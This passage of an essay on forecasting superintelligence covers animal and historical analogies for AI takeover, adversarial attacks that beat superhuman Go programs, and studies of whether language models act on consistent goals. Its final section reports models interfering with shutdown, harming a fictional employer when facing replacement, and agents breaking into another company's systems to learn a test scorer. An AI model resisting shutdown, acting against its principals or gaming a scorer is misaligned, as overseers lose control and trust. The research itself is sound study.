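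Experience with one enemy can also mislead an animal about another. Sperm whales defend themselves against killer whales by gathering at the surface, often in a circle, which made them easy targets for men in open boats. According to a 2021 analysis of logbooks by Hal Whitehead and two colleagues, whalers' success rate in harpooning whales fell by about 58% within a few years of their reaching a new part of the North Pacific. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* attributes this decline to whales copying defensive tactics from other groups. It adds that male sperm whales off Alaska have learned from one another to take fish from fishing lines, which requires them to predict something useful about the crews. Whatever the whales had learned about rowing boats did not save them from engine-powered ships with explosive harpoons, which killed more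 than 700,000 sperm whales in the twentieth century.

Whales sometimes respond to a new threat differently from an old one. *Disturbance-specific social responses in long-finned pilot whales, Globicephala melas* reports that pilot whales mobbed the source of killer whale sounds, a tactic that seems to work against killer whales but would fail against ships. When the whales heard naval sonar some way off, they gathered at the surface instead, perhaps because this kept several responses open until they knew more.

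A more capable agent can also exploit a prediction that is usually right. Zanette and colleagues note that hunters around the Kruger often use barking dogs to drive prey towards armed men. The animal is right that dogs are dangerous, but running from them takes it towards the hunters. The researchers propose using the same weakness to protect rhinoceroses, by playing human voices where poachers are active. Anyone relying on a simple rule about a superintelligence would have to ask what it could do if it knew the rule.

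The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a related failure in 1912. A farmer feeds a chicken every day, then one day wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of evidence that the farmer would feed it, but all of it came from the period when feeding it served his purpose. A machine that behaves well while it still depends on people could mislead an observer in the same way.

### A medieval observer

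Yudkowsky's eleventh-century observer, who couldn't recognise a working design for an air conditioner, shows how badly someone can misjudge the means later people will use. The same observer might do much better at predicting what those people would want, since people then already wanted to keep cool in summer.

A thirteenth-century letter attributed to the English friar Roger Bacon describes ships that one man could steer without any rowers, carriages that would move at great speed without animals, and a flying machine whose passenger would turn a device to make artificial wings beat the air. It claims that people had already built all of these except the flying machine. People had obvious reasons to want all three, and they eventually got them. The letter was less accurate about how they would work. Aeroplanes don't beat their wings, and the letter doesn't mention the engines that made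 all three machines possible.

This letter alone is a poor guide to medieval foresight, because people remember it for the predictions that came true. The medieval observer would also have misjudged what later people would want. Parents who expected to lose several children might have predicted that a rich society with good medicine would have enormous families. When most people farmed, it would have been natural to expect powerful countries to compete mainly for farmland, but in England today only about one worker in a hundred farms.

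The successes and failures both fit the earlier conclusion that claims about resources in general are more reliable than lists of particular resources. Later people did want more energy, faster transport and better materials, as the medieval observer could have guessed. But the observer's guesses about wants succeeded mostly because modern people have the same bodies and kind of brain as medieval people, and so still want warmth, health and sweet food. A superintelligence might not want any of these things for itself, so the observer's success in guessing wants does not carry over.

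People in 1100 had the same kind of brain as people today, so the gap is also smaller than it looks. A baby from 1100 who grew up today could become an air-conditioning engineer. The comparison therefore involves a difference in knowledge, whereas Vinge was worried about a difference between minds. Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that some peoples already find internet civilisation "superhumanly incomprehensible", and inferred that the singularity always lies in the observer's future. But people from societies with little technology regularly learn to use phones and aircraft, which no chimpanzee has done, so his example fits Hanson's view better than Vinge's.

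### The Aztecs and Cortés

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire as a precedent for a takeover by AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Kokotajlo also discussed Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argued that these small groups gained control over far larger populations with fairly modest advantages in technology and experience, and that an AI might likewise take over without being vastly superior.

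The Aztecs understood more about their conquerors than the usual picture of the conquest suggests. The story that they took Cortés for a returning god comes from accounts written after the conquest, and many historians now doubt it. The Aztecs ran an empire that took tribute from its neighbours, so they would have had little trouble understanding invaders who wanted gold and obedience. They had never seen cannon or horses, but according to an account compiled from Aztec witnesses, their warriors noticed that cannon shot travelled in a straight line and began to zigzag and throw themselves flat. They also fixed captured Spanish swords to poles to use against horsemen, and drove stakes into the lake bed to catch Spanish boats.

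Understanding the Spanish weapons was not enough for the Aztecs to defeat the Spanish. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, which had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of its population. Neither side could have foreseen the epidemic's course, because nobody then knew what caused the disease, so even an observer who knew every Spanish intention would have missed one of the main reasons for the Spanish victory.

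The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is seriously limited as evidence about superintelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. It is evidence of what a lead in weapons and experience can do, especially against a divided opponent, but we can learn little from it about how a different kind of mind would use such a lead. The Spaniards seized territory because they wanted gold, land, titles and converts, and a machine would do so only if it had some reason of its own.

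The three conquests are also all cases in which the invaders won. Norse settlers reached North America around the year 1000 with iron weapons, fought the people living there, and went home. An Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896. Anyone estimating how often a better-armed minority wins would have to count these cases too.

### Evolution and the people it produced

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as a warning about training AI. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but it gave people desires for food, sex, affection and status rather than an overriding wish for descendants. Satisfying those desires usually led to descendants in the conditions where people evolved, but people can now satisfy them without having children. Couples use contraception, few men donate to sperm banks, and the average number of children per woman has fallen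 from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine trained towards one result to end up wanting other things in the same way, and to pursue them once it has enough power.

An observer 100,000 years ago who knew only what natural selection favoured could have predicted that people would eat, seek mates and look after their children. The observer would have been wrong about contraception, because selection favoured reproduction without making it people's goal. This is a failure of prediction from design, with natural selection in place of a designer.

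The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to this comparison in 2023, arguing that training an AI is more like what happens to a person's brain during their lifetime than like evolution. Engineers adjust the network itself, whereas evolution changed genes, which set up a brain that then learned from its own experience. People do fairly reliably come to value the things that their experience rewards, such as food and company. Engineers can also test a system and retrain it before they release it, which natural selection can't do.

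These are good reasons not to expect a machine's goals to stray as far as ours did. The basic problem remains that a learner can pick up a stand-in that accompanies the reward during training but not later. The evidence for this comes from more than one species. Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with a kind of brown beer bottle whose colour and texture resemble a female's. The robot that learned to prefer red floors and the agent that began collecting keys for their own sake made the same sort of mistake, although engineers had trained both. The comparison therefore supports a forecast that trained goals may fail in new conditions, but not a forecast of which stand-ins a particular machine would acquire.

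### When a comparison counts as evidence

Anyone can choose a comparison that gives the answer they already expect. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, Vinge noted that many people fear a post-human world because they reason by analogy with how people treat animals. He proposed two other comparisons, with bacteria, which swap genes, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions, and with companies, whose employees usually take their knowledge elsewhere when the company fails. On these comparisons, competition among superhuman minds would be a kind of sharing in which few participants died. Nielsen suggested that people don't dominate bacteria because the two mostly live in different niches, and that a superintelligence might leave people alone for the same reason.

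In 1998 Yudkowsky parodied the debate in biblical language, with each participant recognising the singularity in the terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees models breaking down, and the economist sees a rapid but knowable revolution like the earlier ones. The researcher Matthew Barnett complained more directly in 2024 that people who compare AI to something else often give no reason to think the two are alike in the way that matters, and that others could choose equally loose comparisons that support the opposite conclusion.

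A comparison should count as evidence about a superintelligence only if we can identify the feature that produced the outcome in the known case and have separate grounds for thinking that the new case shares it. We also have to look for cases that had the feature but turned out differently. A comparison that fails this test can still refute a claim that something never happens. The example of Cortés disproves the claim that a few hundred outsiders can't help to bring down an empire, but it doesn't show that another such group would probably succeed.

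| Comparison | What produced the outcome | Whether the new case shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish and people | Goldfish lack language and abstract thought | No, since people have both, though they may lack something else |
| Savanna animals and people | Long experience of people as hunters | No, since nobody has met a superintelligence |
| Medieval observer and the present | Both have human bodies and needs | Only for needs that almost any agent would have, such as energy |
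| Aztecs and Spaniards | Better weapons, local allies, disease and a wish for conquest | Better technology is likely, but the wish depends on the machine's goals |
| Evolution and people | Selection rewarded behaviour that usually led to descendants | Partly, since training can also reward a stand-in |

Researchers have checked the relevant feature in machines only for the evolution comparison, and those machines were far less capable than people. The well-known goldfish comparison illustrates what it would be like to live beside a mind we couldn't understand, but it gives us no independent reason to think that we are in the goldfish's position.

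## Machines that already surpass people at one task

Games provide a measure of how far apart the two sides are, which comparisons with animals and conquered peoples lack. Computer programs overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and a huge number of recorded games show how people fare against much stronger opponents.

### Forecasting the result and forecasting the moves

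In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, each player has a rating based on past results. A win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as zero. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91 per game. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, and a gap of 1,600 gives 0.9999. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. If A scores ten points for each one that B scores, and B does the same against C, then A should score a hundred for each one that C scores. Hardly anyone tests the largest gaps directly, because the weaker player would have to play about 10,000 games to expect a single point. The forecast for such a gap therefore depends on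 reliable results between players whose ratings are closer together.

No human chess player has reached an official rating of 2900, while the best chess programs are rated around 3600. The programs' ratings come from separate lists based on games between programs, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap. Taken at face value, a 700-point gap means that a world champion would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a top program.

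An observer can be about 98% sure that the engine will win, but forecasting its moves is much harder. If the observer has a 50% chance of predicting each move, independently of the others, the chance of predicting all 40 in a game is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹². This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which the outcome is easier to predict than the actions that lead to it.

Most chess players choose the same move as a top engine less than half the time. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the engine Stockfish chooses the same move as players rated 1100 only about 35% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and found that its best versions matched human moves at most 46% of the time. One version matched 40% of the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike. At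 that rate, the chance of matching 40 moves in a row is about one in 10¹⁶. These figures come from people choosing moves in their own games, so someone deliberately trying to guess the engine's move, with plenty of time, might do better.

The figure is surprisingly the same for all three groups, even though a player rated 1900 should score 0.99 against one rated 1100. The weaker player probably makes worse mistakes when they disagree with the engine, and counting matches treats a slightly inferior move and the loss of a queen as the same error. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of course notes, explains that analysts therefore also measure how much value a player loses per move. How often someone can name a stronger player's moves is thus a poor guide to how well they would do against that player.

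A strong chess program isn't automatically good at predicting the moves of weaker players. *Neural Networks for Chess* describes the Maia networks, each of which learned from about 12 million games between people of similar strength. The network for players rated 1100 matched more than half of their moves, far more than Stockfish did. A superintelligence would likewise need evidence about people to predict them, although plenty of it exists.

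*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a presentation on detecting cheats at chess, describes a model that uses a player's rating to give each legal move a probability. From these probabilities, it forecasts how often the player should agree with an engine over many moves, with a margin of error. Real moves are not independent, because players memorise openings and some replies are forced, so the model corrects for this afterwards. It can forecast the overall rate of agreement well despite predicting individual moves poorly. A player who agrees with the engine far more often than forecast may be getting help.

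### Games in which the engine starts without a piece

When both players start with the same pieces, the results show only that the stronger one wins. To find out how large a disadvantage greater ability can overcome, Leela's developers built versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen and invited strong players to play against them. Chess players call this giving odds.

The Leela Chess Zero project published most of the results itself, in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The results of the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's two matches come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum post by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project. The developers benefit from impressive results, but they link to many of the games, which anyone can replay. In the table,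 "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Human player | Leela starts without | Time for the human | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Lost 14–2 |
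| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A rook | 3 min + 2 s | Lost 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Won 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. The main difference between their matches was that Leela used an ordinary network against Navara, and by the time it played Liang its developers had trained one especially for games at odds. A forecast based on Navara's result would have been wrong nine months later.

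The human players' thinking time mattered almost as much as the missing piece. Without a rook, Leela scored 44.5 points out of 59 in blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, where the human players had 90 minutes, Leela scored 22 out of 31 against players with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of only 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference of about 600 points mainly to people playing better when they have more time. Many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings, so the true difference may be smaller.

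Slow games also favoured the human player when Leela gave up only a knight. The former American champion Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, won an eight-game match in January 2025 in which he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum discussion, Leela scored evenly in the games it started without the knight nearer its king, and did much worse without the other knight. The developers estimate that, at this pace, a player needs a rating of about 2600 to match Leela when it gives up a knight, and about 2400 when it gives up a rook.

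An extra rook therefore makes up for a large difference in ability if the player has time to use it. Leela at full strength would have a rating far above 3000, but in Jerusalem it performed like a good master. The extra material doesn't win by itself, though. Nobody in Jerusalem won with below 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents made one serious mistake, and then usually won through smaller mistakes.

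People could predict Leela's general strategy. A player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, and a player who is ahead should seek them, because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be down nine to eight than five to four. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, reports that Navara went into his match with five rules, which included exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions quiet. Nakamura also knew Leela's strategy, and one forum user thought he looked frustrated that it avoided exchanges. The prediction was a structural claim, since it followed from Leela's situation, and it was correct. It helped Navara win his match, but it wasn't enough for Nakamura to win his.

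These events also banned human players from consulting an engine. With Stockfish's help, almost anyone could win with an extra rook. The results are therefore evidence about unaided people, whereas a society facing a superintelligence might have other capable machines to help it.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The Elo formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Researchers have found an exception in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

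At first the adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without looking ahead, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. After the researchers blocked this, the adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

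This method won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the method still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary scored 97.3% against the Go program KataGo, which under the Elo formula should put its rating about 620 points higher. Yet amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs. Elo gives each player a single number, so no set of ratings can describe this circle. A forecaster who judged each program by its results against people would have confidently predicted that KataGo would beat the adversary.

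People can copy the method. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He was a far weaker player than the program, whereas the player who gave away pieces and won in the chess matches was far stronger than the opponent. Other players have since used similar attacks against several strong Go programs.

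KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This protected it against the original adversary, but after the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs by training new adversaries against each.

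| Repair | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make some attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. New weaknesses also appeared. Another adversary got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stopped it from taking one back.

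The ring attack is easy to explain to novices, who can then defend against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs don't learn this defence because they train by playing against themselves. A program that never builds or attacks such rings will rarely see what happens to them, however many games it plays. The vision transformer had the same weakness, which is evidence against an earlier theory that the type of network caused it.

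Wang and colleagues reasoned that KataGo must have weaknesses, because no one can compute perfect play in Go, but they could not have predicted which ones. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the ring attack before. To find it, the researchers had a second program practise against a copy of KataGo. People might not be able to practise on a superintelligence, and it might correct its mistakes after the first defeat, whereas KataGo stayed the same from game to game. A forecaster can therefore expect a highly capable system to have unknown weaknesses, but has no reason to rely on people finding them in time.

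### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People might predict a stronger player better if they could learn to think more like it. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from its network. The rules of chess evidently lead very different learners to some of the same ideas.

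Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. For a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a sequence that it considered and rejected, the researchers searched for another list, *v*, such that

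*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They also made *v* rely on as few numbers as possible. Such a *v* is a candidate concept, because it picks out something that the preferred sequence has more of. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers tested whether each candidate could be taught. They used it to select example positions, trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether that version improved on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than grandmasters' games did.

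Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in each of a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 puzzles to 5 out of 12, and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

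In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opposing king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing the calculations. The lesson did not work for another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a pawn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for this concept before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards.

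Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because only four grandmasters took part. They also note that the lesson may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's explanations, so it can't separate this from any effect of the explanations themselves.

The result gives some support to the view that people can follow a superhuman mind if someone explains its ideas. But the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can understand. The result also suggests that predicting such a mind is hard, because even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of the test positions, though the researchers had picked difficult ones.

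### What changes outside a game

A rating can predict a result only where the goal is known, as it is in a game, and only if there is a record of past results. KataGo had an excellent record, but it did not predict how KataGo would do against an opponent that played in an unfamiliar way. The first superintelligence would have no record of competing with people in the world at large, and its record on tests would cover only situations the testers had thought of.

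Contests outside chess don't have a complete set of rules, so the handicap games could be misleading in either direction. Leela can't recover its missing rook or recruit another player, but a machine that began with few resources might earn money, copy itself or persuade people to help, so an initial disadvantage would matter less than it does in chess. People would also have options that Nakamura did not, since they could refuse to compete, work together, use other machines or slow the contest down. The difference between the blitz and Jerusalem results suggests that slowing it down could help a great deal, provided that people still controlled the pace.

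In chess, the advantage of a stronger mind is also limited, because no one can do better than perfect play. Computers have produced tables giving the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A player using these tables from a winning position will beat any opponent, however intelligent. Near perfect play, extra ability helps little, and the best engines usually draw with each other from the normal starting position. No such tables exist for running a company or persuading a voter, so a forecaster can't tell how far the limit lies above the best human performance.

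## Whether today's models become more goal-directed as they grow more capable

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off because its goal of playing chess stays the same. A system whose goal changed from day to day would have much less reason to protect itself or gather resources, however clever it was. Researchers can test whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. One line of work finds that larger models make more consistent choices, while another finds that models' failures are less consistent on longer tasks. These results differ partly because they measure different things.

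### Choices that fit a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. They took a model to prefer the event it picked more often. The main text gives the number of models as 23, but an appendix lists 33.

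Researchers tested models for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. Someone who chose at random between each pair of three events would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each event *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

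P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* is one unit above *y* and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. In 20 small scenarios, these models tended to rate a starting situation by how likely it was to lead to a good ending. The pattern disappeared when the odds were unrealistic, for instance when hard work reduced the chance of promotion. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the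 time.

The models' rankings give mixed support to Bostrom's list of shared goals. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed, as he would expect. But they were more opposed to gaining power by force, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with capability. Developers train models to disapprove of violence, so the answers about force may reflect what a model has learned to say.

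A model asked to choose between two events labelled "A" and "B" may favour one letter regardless of the events. Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes did this, and they treated it as indifference. Averaging over both orders made the utilities predict the models' choices better, but it can't show whether a model weighed two events and found them equal or had no view at all. The rankings were still fairly stable. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or added typing errors.

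### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

Structural claims concern what a system will do to get what it wants, so a consistent ranking of options is not enough to support them. A food critic can rank dishes consistently without wanting to cook any of them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that stated preferences often differ from behaviour, in language models as well as in people.

Studies of behaviour partly confirm the trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined models' choices between real-world tasks and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. It also cites a 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in such choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could not reproduce models' numerical judgements of goods offered at a listed price.

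*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model would work harder for something it ranked highly. The researchers first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

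Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the untied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. The models could have done better, because an explicit appeal to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28. They also did worse work when the sponsor would fund a plainly harmful cause than when there was no cause.

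The experiment is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring about the ones it ranks highest. It is weaker evidence about agents that can act over many steps, because the models in the test could influence the outcome only by writing well. A model might also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Still, anyone who wants to predict resource-seeking from the utilities Mazeika and colleagues measured now has to show that models act on them.

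### Systematic and random errors

Another way to look for a goal is to watch how a system fails. If it makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong thing. If it makes a different mistake each time, it is probably not pursuing any particular wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

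error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of the error, or how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is the random part, or how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors follow no pattern.

Suppose a model attempts a programming job many times and its code passes an automatic check in a fraction *q* of the attempts. By their formula for coding tasks, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so here it equals *q*. It is 0 for a check that the model always fails and 0.9 for one that it fails once in ten attempts.

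The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, programming, and questions about AI safety. The team also trained its own small networks.

| What changed | Effect on the random share of error |
|---|---|
| Questions that take longer reasoning or more actions | Rose |
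| Longer attempts at the same question, compared with shorter ones | Rose, with similar accuracy |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Stayed the same or rose, with noisy results |
| Larger networks trained to copy an optimiser | Rose |
| A larger allowance for reasoning | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini | Fell |

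The optimiser in the table is a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers to imitate its steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error. They concluded that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

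The team also reports a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its members, published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. With so few judges, the survey mainly shows how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent". A thermostat seems coherent because it does one thing, and Google seems less coherent because it does thousands, but Google is better at achieving its goals.

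Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that the paper's measure can't support this. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong contributor RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is random, but the total error is so small that the model rarely misses its target. He adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

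Sohl-Dickstein replied that the near-perfect model would still be the better one to have, because its wrong aims would vary between copies and over time. This is a reasonable point about what failures will look like, but forecasts of shared instrumental goals are mostly about what agents need in order to succeed. An agent that finishes 99 of every 100 long projects needs energy and time for all of them, whether or not its failures are random. In the comments under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

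*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the finding that models' answers vary more after longer reasoning. A long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the questions and reveal nothing special about the models. The correlation still holds, but the objection weakens the inference that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its aim.

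Hägele and colleagues also point out that systematic error can come from a model that misses its training target, or from a target that differs from what the developers intended. They think their tasks had little error of the second kind, since exam questions have right answers. Suppose a less clear-cut task produced 10 units of random error, 5 units from missing the target and 1 unit from a badly chosen target. If a much more capable model cut the first two by a factor of 100, the badly chosen target would account for about 87% of the remaining error. Their results therefore don't imply that a superintelligence would fail at random, because greater capability doesn't correct a wrong target.

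### Instrumental goals that nobody assigned

Some experiments have tested for the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple problems to solve and set the computer to shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, and in one setup a model did so in 97% of runs. The rates depended heavily on how clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was and where it appeared in the prompt.

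Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated an early version of the test. The models had been instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and their written reasoning was mostly about finishing. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. This suggests the models had misjudged which instruction mattered more and were not trying to survive for its own sake. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly instructed not to, so ambiguity may not explain every case.

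The explanation from ambiguous instructions is compatible with Omohundro's argument, since he also expected machines to avoid shutdown only as a means to something else. But here the goal came from the prompt, and a clearer prompt removed it. An agent with a lasting goal of its own would be harder to correct.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they faced replacement or a conflict with their employer's plans. Models from every developer harmed the employer in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 did so in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The designers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to succeed, so the rates aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary use. *The Logic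 of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such results to the combination of a goal, tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

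Most of these tests examine finished models. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They gave 16 successive versions the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception, and another model judged whether each answer contained reasoning of that kind. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

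| Stage of training | Share of answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
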